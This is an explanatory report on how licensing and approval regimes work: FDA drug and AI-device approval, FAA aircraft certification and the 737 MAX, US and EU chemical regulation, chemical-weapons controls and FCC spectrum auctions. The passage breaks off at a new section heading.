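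There is fairly strong evidence that the 1962 law made new drugs rarer and more expensive to develop. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24m to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to a 1985 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Critics called the resulting delay in new drugs the "drug lag". The evidence for Peltzman's estimate of the net harm is much weaker.

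### Is the FDA too strict or too lax?

A change in 1992 gave researchers a better test. Drug companies agreed to pay application fees, and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines in return. The fees paid for 60% more reviewers, and typical approval times fell from more than two years to about one.

The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that getting drugs to patients sooner had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000 years. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later than those it approved at other times. Together these findings suggest that hiring reviewers was an excellent use of money, but that hurrying them to meet deadlines was unwise.

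The FDA's usual standard of proof gives a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the best standard for different diseases, weighing the harm from side effects against the harm from going untreated. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few good treatments, they would accept a chance of 24–28%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, they would allow only 1.2–1.5%. By this measure, the FDA is too strict about some diseases and slightly too lax about others.

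### Faster routes, and what happened to their evidence

The FDA can give an important drug a priority review, with a target of six months instead of ten. It can also accept weaker evidence through accelerated approval, which it formalised in 1992 amid pressure from people with AIDS. Under this process, a company can win approval by showing that its drug changes something likely to predict a benefit, such as the size of a tumour. The company must then run another trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

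Many of these trials have been disappointing. Bishal Gyawali and colleagues found that, of 93 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval up to 2017, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19. Ian Liu and colleagues later examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up, and found that 43% had shown a clinical benefit. The FDA had nevertheless converted 63% to full approval, partly because it sometimes accepts another indirect measure as confirmation.

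A drug can stay on the market after a failed trial. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer resisted withdrawal, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm won accelerated approval in 2021 because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although none of the FDA's outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. Its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. Congress responded to such cases in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that the trial meant to confirm a drug's benefit start before approval, and by simplifying withdrawal.

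Regulators can sometimes move quickly without accepting weaker evidence. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their COVID-19 vaccine in a trial of about 43,000 people. Eight people in the vaccinated group caught the disease, compared with 162 in the placebo group. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December 2020, less than eight months after the first volunteer received a dose. The companies had saved time by overlapping the trial phases and starting manufacturing before they knew the result, and governments had promised to buy the doses.

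### Approving future updates to an AI medical device

A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but software keeps changing, which is a problem for medical devices that use AI, such as programs that look for signs of a stroke in brain scans. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, mostly after their makers showed that they were similar enough to a device already on sale. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application.

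Since 2022, American law has allowed makers of medical devices to seek approval for future changes along with the device. They do this by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which, under FDA guidance, should list the planned changes, explain how each will be made and tested, and assess the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in the brain. Its plan might allow it to retrain the program on images from new makes of scanner and release the new version without asking the FDA again, as long as that version still finds at least 92% of bleeds in a fixed set of 2,000 scans that the company never uses for training. If the new version falls short, the company has to keep the old one. Teaching the program to detect tumours as well would change the device's purpose, so the company would need to submit a new application.

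The company runs these tests itself, and the FDA can inspect its records afterwards, so the plan amounts to self-certification within a licence. The plan depends on everyone knowing in advance what the device is for and how to measure its performance. A general-purpose AI model, however, has no single intended use.

### Three certificates for every airliner

The FAA approves an airliner's design, its factory and each aircraft separately.

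A type certificate covers the design. The maker and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. Normally these are the rules in force when the maker applied, plus special conditions for anything those rules do not cover. They then agree how to show compliance with each rule, by calculation, laboratory work or flight tests. The structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and everyone must be able to leave a large cabin within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Any failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. The Boeing 787 took eight years from application to certificate.

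A production certificate shows that a factory and its quality system can produce copies that match the approved design. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is in a safe condition, before it can fly passengers. The airline and the pilots also need licences. If a fault appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes repairs compulsory or grounds the aircraft.

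Flying has become very safe under this system. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that one in 350,000 passengers boarding a flight worldwide died in an accident or attack in 1968–77, compared with one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. A collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, although the jet's design does not seem to have been at fault.

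These figures do not isolate the effect of certification, since the United States already certified aircraft in the 1920s, when flying was dangerous. Jet engines, better radar, simulators and independent crash investigations also made flying safer. Investigations and certification reinforce each other, because a crash often leads to a new rule for later designs. After metal fatigue tore apart two British Comet airliners in 1954, for example, regulators paid far more attention to how cracks grow.

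### The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of delegation

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. It appoints manufacturers' employees to do much of the work, and since 2009 it has mostly delegated to whole units within companies. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take 10,000 more staff and $1.8bn a year.

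Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so only the changed parts had to meet newer rules, and airlines could avoid expensive retraining. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down.

The first version of MCAS needed two kinds of sensor reading, worked only at high speed and could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let it act on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. The new version could also act repeatedly. The FAA engineers who had assessed the first version did not get a full account of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual,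 and the official who agreed did not know about the new version.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and didn't report it.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying, although its own analysis suggested there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157. China grounded the MAX the next day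 and other countries followed. The FAA was among the last regulators to do so.

How much delegation was to blame is still disputed. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much, and to people whose employer could pressure them. By late 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. But a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had found earlier in 2020 that the delegation system was sound, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would not have made it safer.

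FAA staff also made mistakes, particularly after the first crash. But the worst failure before the crashes was that the people checking the design did not know how it had changed. Every regulator relies on applicants for information, but delegation makes this worse because it leaves fewer outsiders able to notice that something is missing.

The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilot. Pilots must train for it in a simulator. A law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work. It also requires makers to disclose safety-critical systems and lets the FAA fine managers who interfere with delegated staff. The FAA must now check the maker's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating the approval of novel features.

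In 2019 the FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, but this did not prevent the next failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, because Boeing's workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. The FAA itself had issued that aircraft's certificate about ten weeks earlier, but a final inspection doesn't involve looking behind the cabin walls.

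### Why approval suits pills and airliners

The FDA and the FAA each judge a discrete product. Every suzetrigine tablet contains the same molecule, so doctors can learn something from a trial on 2,200 people about how the drug will affect the next million. Boeing changed the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software, but the FAA's understanding of it wasn't updated, and 737 MAX planes later crashed.

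Drug and aircraft regulators can also directly measure what matters, such as a patient's pain over 48 hours or the load at which a wing breaks, and these results are hard to dispute. Accelerated approval, in which the FDA accepts an indirect measure of a drug's benefit, has the worst record of any part of the drug system.

Officials learn from experience which tests to demand, and they do worse without it. The 787 was the first large airliner to rely on its kind of lithium-ion battery. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two did so within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. The FAA grounded the 787 for three months in 2013 while Boeing redesigned the battery and its casing.

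As that case suggests, the FDA and the FAA can both correct a mistaken approval. The FAA can ground a fleet within hours, and regulators around the world grounded 387 MAX aircraft in March 2019. Drugs are harder to withdraw, as the dispute over Makena showed, but pharmacies can still return their stock.

### The FDA and the FAA in 2026

The FDA entered 2026 with fewer staff and many new promises to work faster. The Trump administration cut about 3,500 of the agency's roughly 20,000 jobs in 2025. It said it had spared drug reviewers, but some of those who left had supported the reviewers' work. The FDA's drug centre had at least five leaders that year, yet it approved 46 new drugs, compared with 50 in 2024.

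In 2025 the FDA started a voucher programme that aims for decisions in one to two months on drugs it considers national priorities. In February 2026 the agency's leaders said that one good trial with supporting evidence, instead of two trials, would become the default for approval. The law had allowed this since 1997, and the FDA had already approved many recent drugs this way. Companies' fees pay for much of the reviewing, and Congress has to renew them by the end of September 2027.

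The FAA has been returning some powers to Boeing while keeping others. In September 2025 it let the company issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787 again, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA had capped MAX production at 38 a month after the Alaska Airlines accident, and it raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. Boeing began 2026 still waiting for type certificates for the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, which were years behind schedule.

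The FAA is moving away from requiring approval for small aircraft. Since 2004, makers of light-sport aircraft have been able to declare that their designs meet an agreed industry standard instead of obtaining a type certificate. Since July 2026, the FAA has also allowed this self-certification for larger and faster aircraft, including some with four seats.

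## Why are most chemicals sold without prior approval?

For decades, an American company that invented a new solvent or plastic additive only had to tell the government before selling it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals but not pesticides, drugs, cosmetics or food additives, which have their own laws. Congress let companies keep selling existing substances and required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prove a danger before restricting any of them.

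### The 1976 Act

When the EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 substances were already in commerce, according to the GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005). Companies could go on making all of them without a review.

A company with a new substance had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making it. The notice described the chemical, its intended uses, the expected volume and any test results the company had. Companies did not have to run tests, and most didn't. EPA scientists instead estimated a chemical's toxicity with models that compared its structure with those of tested chemicals. The EPA thought these models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, but the GAO found that they were not always accurate. A company could also increase production or find new uses after the review, usually without telling the EPA.

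If the EPA did not act in time, the company could go ahead. Before 2016, the EPA dropped about 80% of notices without making any finding about risk, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

Old chemicals were harder to regulate. Before the EPA could order tests on one, it had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, or that companies produced a lot of it and much of it reached people or the environment. By 2005 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 old chemicals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* reports that the EPA had restricted only five chemicals under the Act.

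Companies were introducing over 700 new chemicals a year, and without test data, nobody knew how many were dangerous. If few were, light regulation was reasonable, because a drug-style approval system would have cost more than it saved.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades after someone inhales them. The EPA started work on a ban in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, and would cost $450m to $800m, or roughly $2m to $5m per life saved.

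In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the EPA's asbestos ban back to the agency. The judges agreed that asbestos was toxic but thought the EPA had not justified a ban. The Act required the agency to use "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. According to the court, this meant starting with the mildest option, working out its costs and benefits, and moving to a harsher one only if the milder one was inadequate. The EPA had considered several versions of the ban that differed only in their dates, and had not calculated how many lives a weaker rule would save.

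Some of the court's criticisms were fair. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at a cost of $43m to $76m each. The EPA also refused to assess the harm from substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. But the EPA's worst technical mistake made the ban look less useful than it was. It counted lives saved only up to 2000, although a 20-year-old starting work would have faced risks for more than 30 years after that.

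The EPA had also planned to ban some products that had no good substitute and let companies apply for a waiver if none appeared in time. The court pointed out that this would shift part of the burden of proof to the companies, and ruled that the waiver did not excuse the agency from proving its own case.

The EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* confirms that only the ban on new uses survived. In a law review article, Rothschild (2024) reports that the EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the old Act.

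American asbestos use fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by 2020, as workplace limits tightened and victims sued. The RAND Corporation estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, and that companies and insurers had spent about $70bn on them. Liability made asbestos too expensive to sell only after people had been exposed to it for decades.

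### The 2016 reform

A 2016 amendment, supported by both parties in Congress, removed the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. It also turned the notification system for new chemicals into a licensing system by requiring the agency to reach a finding on each one before anyone makes it. If the 90 days pass without a finding, the company has to wait.

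The table shows what happened to the 2,299 notices that left the system between June 2016 and July 2025.

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The EPA allowed the chemical without restrictions | 787 | 34% |
| The EPA allowed it with restrictions | 1,016 | 44% |
| The EPA barred it, in some cases until the company had tested it | 23 | 1% |
| The company withdrew its notice | 473 | 21% |

The EPA rarely refuses a chemical, but some of the companies that withdrew probably expected a refusal. A court overturned nine of the 23 prohibitions. These nine concerned Inhance, which treats plastic with fluorine. The process creates some PFAS, chemicals that barely break down in nature, and the EPA had classed it as a "significant new use", which needs prior review. According to Mondaq's *EPA Exceeds Statutory Authority In PFAS Fluorination Case* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled that a process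 unchanged since 1983 could not be new. The EPA would instead have to use its powers over existing chemicals, which require it to weigh costs and benefits.

The reform gave the EPA about five times as many findings to make. The agency typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022, according to the GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). The American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry association, counted 446 notices under review, 307 of which had been waiting at least a year. The EPA isn't responsible for all of that time, since about a third of the notices pending in July 2025 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. The backlog, including applications for exemptions, fell from 584 in January 2026 to 571 in June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

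These delays can harm the public as well as the applicants. While a new chemical is under review, customers keep buying existing ones, which may be more dangerous. Some manufacturers told the GAO that the delays gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage.

Companies also file fewer notices than they used to. John Carey of the fragrance and ingredients company dsm-firmenich told a House subcommittee that the EPA received 593 in 2015 and 154 in 2025, according to Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). He presented the decline as a sign that innovation had moved abroad. But the sharpest drop in the EPA's own figures was from 371 in fiscal 2018 to 178 in fiscal 2019. The agency raised its standard fee from $2,500 to $16,000 at the start of fiscal 2019, so higher fees, and a rush to file before they rose, probably explain part of the decline.

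Republicans in Congress proposed changes to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in early 2026. Under the House draft, the EPA would review only the uses a company lists in its notice, and would no longer have to consider other uses it could reasonably foresee. The draft would also let the EPA exempt chemicals already approved by another country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). At a House hearing, Tracey Woodruff of the University of California, San Francisco, objected that the EPA would find it harder to get the data it needs.

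The Senate held a hearing on its own draft in March. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, welcomed parts of the draft. But she said about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left in the past year and reform would fail without more resources (National Law Review, *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, 2026). Congress had passed neither draft by mid-November.

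### Old chemicals after the reform

The 2016 law also required the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals, with at least 20 evaluations under way at a time. The EPA's inventory contains 86,862 chemicals, of which 42,578 are in active use. At a rate of 20 every three years, evaluating all the active chemicals would take more than 6,000 years. Most don't need a full evaluation, but the order in which the EPA evaluates chemicals matters a great deal.

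In March 2024 the EPA finally banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. Opponents challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, which had not decided the case by June 2026.

On 15 September 2026 the same court struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent in some paint strippers that has killed workers who inhaled its fumes in enclosed spaces. According to the National Law Review's *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (2026), the court held that the EPA must judge each use of a chemical separately and consider the protective equipment workers actually use. It also criticised the EPA for relying on one study of 12 people to set a short-term exposure limit of 16 parts per million, compared with 125 in the existing workplace standard.

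According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the judges wrote that the Act "does not authorize anything like a precautionary or lowest possible risk principle". The reform therefore made a ban easier to justify but did not shift the burden of proof for old chemicals. A company must wait for the EPA to study a new chemical before selling it, but can keep selling an old one while the agency studies it, writes a rule and defends the rule in court.

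### Europe's "no data, no market"

Europe also used to regulate new chemicals more strictly than existing ones. From 1981, companies had to test new chemicals, even those they sold in very small amounts, but could keep selling about 100,000 existing ones. Governments selected only 141 of these for full risk assessment. A company that invented a replacement for an existing chemical therefore had to pay for tests that the existing one didn't need.

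The EU largely ended this exemption in 2007 with its REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Under the slogan "no data, no market", anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit data on its hazards, with more data required for larger volumes. Companies had to register the old substances they sold in the largest amounts, and some of the most dangerous ones, by 2010. The deadlines for smaller volumes were 2013 and 2018.

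The European Chemicals Agency registers chemicals without approving them. It checks that a company's file is complete, and the company can generally begin production if it hears no objection within three weeks. The company itself assesses whether its chemical is safe to use. Officials therefore don't have to judge every substance in advance, but weak evidence can get through. Companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by the 2018 deadline, and a German government study that year found that roughly a third of the files it examined for high-volume chemicals did not meet the data requirements.

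REACH requires authorisation, a stricter procedure, for some substances that cause cancer, damage fertility, or build up in the body and the environment. The EU has identified about 250 substances of very high concern and put 59 entries on the list that requires authorisation. After a set date, nobody may use a listed substance without permission for that particular use. Applicants must show that they control the risk adequately or, if they cannot, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. This resembles the waiver that the EPA had planned for asbestos, but here the law itself puts the burden of proof on the company.

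Authorisation can still be slow and messy. The European Commission granted a group of suppliers permission to sell chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in chrome plating, to many small firms. In 2023 the EU's highest court annulled most of that decision because the Commission had not properly established the risks or the lack of alternatives. The Commission then asked for a general restriction on chromium trioxide and similar chemicals instead, partly to avoid having to handle many separate applications.

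In a 2018 review, the Commission estimated that registration had cost companies €2.3bn to €2.6bn, and put the potential benefits to health and the environment at around €100bn over 25 to 30 years. The benefit figure is a projection that depends heavily on how much disease chemicals cause, which is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that REACH produced data on old chemicals, which the American Act mostly failed to do.

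### Pesticides

Pesticides are designed to kill, and farmers spray them on food, so governments require approval for them. American companies have had to register pesticides since 1947, and since 1972 the EPA has had to weigh each pesticide's risks against its benefits. According to a study for the industry, developing a new active ingredient takes about 12 years and costs around $300m, including the search for the ingredient and the many candidates that fail.

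Older pesticides had entered the market on much weaker evidence. In 1988 Congress ordered the EPA to review those registered before November 1984 and required companies to supply the missing data. The EPA grouped the ingredients into 613 cases. It completed reviews of 384, often adding restrictions. The other 229 left the market, mostly because their makers withdrew them.

The EU's review had a larger effect. About 1,000 active substances were on sale in 1993, and only about 250 passed. Officials rejected about 70 after reviewing them. Roughly two-thirds left the market because nobody submitted a complete file or the maker withdrew it.

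Requiring data therefore removed far more products than official refusals did, including some that were not dangerous. A company may abandon a safe pesticide if sales are too small to pay for the studies, which can leave growers of minor crops with few ways to control a pest.

### Weapon ingredients and plant security

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, controls chemicals partly through lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and some of their closest precursors, the chemicals used to make them. A country may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Britain, for example, requires a licence to make or possess them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more ordinary uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Companies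 that handle more than a set amount of these chemicals must report to their government, and international inspectors can visit.

Many governments also license exports of precursors. In January 2012, during Syria's civil war, Britain allowed a company to export sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride to Syria. Both chemicals can be used to make sarin. Britain revoked the licences six months later, before the company had shipped anything.

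Lists also go out of date. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, and member states added them later. Chlorine is on no schedule because industry and waterworks need huge amounts of it, although Syrian forces used it as a weapon. The convention covers these gaps by banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not.

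The United States also had security rules for sites that stored dangerous chemicals. From 2007, sites holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. Around 3,200 high-risk sites had to submit security plans for approval and have the department check staff against a terrorist watch list. A plant could operate while it waited for approval. Congress also barred the department from rejecting a plan merely because it lacked a particular security measure, and exempted public waterworks, many of which store chlorine.

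Congress had only authorised this programme temporarily. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and it lapsed on 28 July 2023. The plants stayed open, but compulsory inspections and watch-list checks stopped. Because the law had an expiry date, one senator's objection was enough to end controls that would have stayed in force under a permanent law.

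### Exemptions inside licensing laws

Legislators exempt existing products because no agency can review a whole market at once, and because the products' makers and users would resist a sudden ban. They would face the same choice with AI models released before a licensing law took effect. An exemption for old products can also extend to new ones. A new medical device can be sold in the United States because it resembles one already on sale, which may itself have qualified by resembling an earlier one, in a chain going back to products from before 1976. The DePuy ASR metal hip reached American patients this way without a clinical trial. Its maker recalled it in 2010 because too many were failing, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

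Small volumes usually mean less exposure, and a full review could cost more than the profit on a few tonnes of a specialist chemical. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kg of a new chemical a year can therefore ask the EPA for an exemption, which involves a 30-day review instead of a full one. The EPA can still refuse, and the company may use the chemical only for the purposes it described, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. Between June 2016 and July 2025 the EPA granted 2,048 exemptions, mostly of this type, and denied 369.

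Woodruff told Congress that the exempted chemicals included more than 600 PFAS. Annual weight is a poor measure of risk for a substance that lasts for decades, because its releases build up from year to year. In December 2024 the EPA made new PFAS ineligible for the exemption.

Research exemptions exist because nobody can test a substance without first making some. The American chemicals law lets companies make small quantities for research without notifying the government first, as long as a qualified person supervises the work, but it sets no fixed limit on the amount. Such exemptions can fail if research becomes a form of distribution, as it did when thalidomide reached about 20,000 American patients through more than 1,000 doctors.

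Congress required approval for food additives in 1958 but exempted ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, so that nobody would need permission to use salt or vinegar. But a company can decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, without having to tell the FDA. Some companies notify the agency voluntarily. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 of these notices from 1997 to 2012 and found that the experts who judged the ingredient safe always either worked for the maker or its consultants, or had been chosen by them.

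In 2022 almost 400 people reported falling ill, and more than 130 went to hospital, after eating a frozen lentil dish from the American company Daily Harvest. The FDA suspected the dish's tara flour, an ingredient the agency had never evaluated, and in 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not qualify for the exemption from prior approval. In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to declare their own ingredients safe without notifying the agency.

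## Why is radio spectrum auctioned, and could permits for AI be sold the same way?

A radio receiver picks out a station by tuning to its frequency, the number of times a second that the station's waves rise and fall. If two nearby stations use the same frequency, the receiver gets both and listeners may not be able to make out either. Useful frequencies are limited, because the lowest carry little information and the highest fade within a short distance. Governments license transmitters mainly because of this scarcity, and since the 1990s many have sold the licences at auction.

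### The first radio licences

In 1912, a few months after the *Titanic* sank, the United States began requiring every radio transmitter to have a licence from the commerce secretary. Amateur operators had crowded the airwaves with rumours during the rescue, so the same law confined them to wavelengths that seemed almost useless. But it gave the secretary no clear power to refuse a licence. When broadcasting boomed in the 1920s, Secretary Herbert Hoover tried to assign each station a frequency and hours, and courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that he had no authority to do this. In the seven months after he gave up, about 200 new stations started up, and existing ones changed frequency or raised their power.

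The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission that could choose among applicants according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) inherited that test in 1934 and still uses it. A licence holder may use a frequency for a fixed period but does not own it.

The economist Thomas Hazlett thinks courts could have dealt with interference on their own. In 1926 an Illinois judge ordered a newcomer to stay at least 50 kilohertz away from the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, which had used its frequency first. Congress acted about three months later, so nobody knows whether other courts would have ruled the same way.

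### Coase's case for selling rights

The economist Ronald Coase's 1959 article *The Federal Communications Commission* argued that the government should sell radio frequencies. Officials justified choosing broadcasters on the grounds that frequencies were scarce. Coase replied that land, steel and labour are scarce too, and that buyers compete for them by price without a commission to decide who deserves them. He blamed the chaos on the airwaves in the 1920s on a lack of property rights, and compared it to a field that nobody could own, where one person would plant wheat and another would build a house on top of it.

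Coase argued that once the law defines the rights, it matters much less who gets them first. Suppose a frequency is worth $1m to a taxi company and $3m to a television station. The station will end up with it, either by receiving it first or by buying it from the taxi company for something between those sums. The first allocation determines only who gets the money. This works if bargaining is easy, and Coase accepted that it may not be when one transmitter disturbs thousands of people. He developed the idea in 1960 in *The Problem of Social Cost*, one of the most cited articles in economics.

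Coase also worried about press freedom. Americans would never have accepted a federal commission that decided who could publish newspapers, and he saw no good reason to treat broadcasters differently. When he presented his proposal to the FCC, a commissioner asked whether it was a joke.

### Hearings and lotteries

For decades the FCC gave away spectrum licences. If several applicants wanted the same one, it held a comparative hearing, where lawyers argued over whose client had better experience, local ties and plans. This was slow even for a handful of television stations. In 1982 the FCC received about 200 applications for mobile phone licences in the 30 largest cities, and many of the applicants were hard to tell apart.

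Congress had by then allowed the FCC to choose winners by lottery, and the FCC did so for smaller cities from 1984. New firms prepared applications for anyone who paid a fee, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for mobile phone licences. In one lottery a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and then sold it to a telephone company for $41m. The Commerce Department estimated that the mobile phone licences the government gave away in the 1980s were worth about $46bn.

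As Coase would have predicted, most licences ended up with telephone companies anyway. But the companies had to buy them one by one, which delayed national networks. In 1991 Jeffrey Rohlfs and colleagues estimated that delays in licensing mobile phones had cost the country about $86bn. In 1997 the FCC compared how long each method of assigning licences took.

| Method | How the FCC chose the winner | Average time from application to licence | Who received the licence's value |
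|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | Judged the applicants' merits | 720 days | The winner, less legal costs |
| Lottery | Drew a name | 412 days | The winner, often a speculator |
| Auction | Took the highest bid | 233 days | Mostly the Treasury |

Congress gave the FCC the power to hold auctions in August 1993, in a law meant to cut the budget deficit. The law told the FCC to help small businesses take part and barred it from choosing a frequency's use based mainly on how much money the government would make. Existing broadcasters kept their licences without paying.

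### How a simultaneous multiple-round auction works

New Zealand had already shown that the rules of an auction matter. In 1990 it sold spectrum by sealed bids, and each winner paid only the second-highest bid. One company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, because hardly anyone else wanted that licence.

The FCC adopted a design by the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, which works roughly as follows:

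1. Each bidder pays a deposit. The larger the deposit, the more licences it may bid on.
2. Bidding opens on all the licences at once, and in each round the bidders submit their offers in secret.
3. After the round, the FCC publishes the highest bid on each licence. Anyone who wants to beat it must usually offer about 10% more in a later round.
4. A bidder that makes too few bids loses the right to bid on as many licences later, so nobody can wait quietly until the end.
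5. Bidding on every licence stays open until a round passes without a new bid on any of them.
6. The winners pay, and the FCC checks their applications before it issues the licences.

All the licences stay open to bids, so a company that finds Chicago too expensive can switch to Detroit. As a result, similar licences usually sell for similar prices. The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten national paging licences for $617m in 47 rounds.

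Open bidding helps honest bidders, but it also helps those who want to collude. In a 1996–97 auction, US West wanted a rival to stop bidding on Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. So it bid on Iowa licences that the rival was winning, in amounts ending in 378. The rival stopped bidding on Rochester. The FCC later made bidders choose their bids from a list of set amounts.

### The bidder who wins half of what it needs

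Licences are often worth more together than apart, because a phone company with licences for two neighbouring regions can offer customers better coverage. Suppose an auction has two licences, A and B, and three bidders, who value them as follows in millions of dollars.

| | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Bidder 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

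Bidder 1 hopes to get both licences for less than 30, so it keeps bidding on A after the price passes 10. Bidder 2 gives up at 12, which leaves bidder 1 leading with a bid of 13. Since B would raise the value of bidder 1's licences from 10 to 30, bidder 1 is willing to bid up to 20 for it, but bidder 3, who is still bidding on B, offers 21. Bidder 1 pays 13 for A, which is worth only 10 to it without B, and loses 3.

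Economists call this the exposure problem. Bidder 1 could avoid it by stopping at 10, but might then miss a profitable deal. If bidder 3 had valued B at only 11, bidder 1 could have won A for 13 and B for 12 and made a profit of 5. The public also loses when bidder 1 wins only A, because the licences go to uses worth 35 (10 for A and 25 for B) instead of the 37 they would be worth if bidder 2 won A.

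Package bids solve this problem by letting bidder 1 make an all-or-nothing offer of up to 30 for both licences. The auctioneer accepts whichever combination of bids adds up to the most. Bidders 2 and 3 can together offer up to 37, so they win, and bidder 1 pays nothing.

However, bidders 2 and 3 now have to outbid bidder 1 together, and each would like the other to pay more. If bidder 1 offers 30, bidder 2 would rather pay 6 and let bidder 3 pay 25, while bidder 3 would rather pay 19 and let bidder 2 pay 12. If both hold out, bidder 1 wins even though it values the licences less than they do together. Package bidding can also become very complicated, since 200 licences can form about 10^60 packages. The FCC has used it sparingly, while Britain and several other countries have used it more.

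### What the auctions have raised

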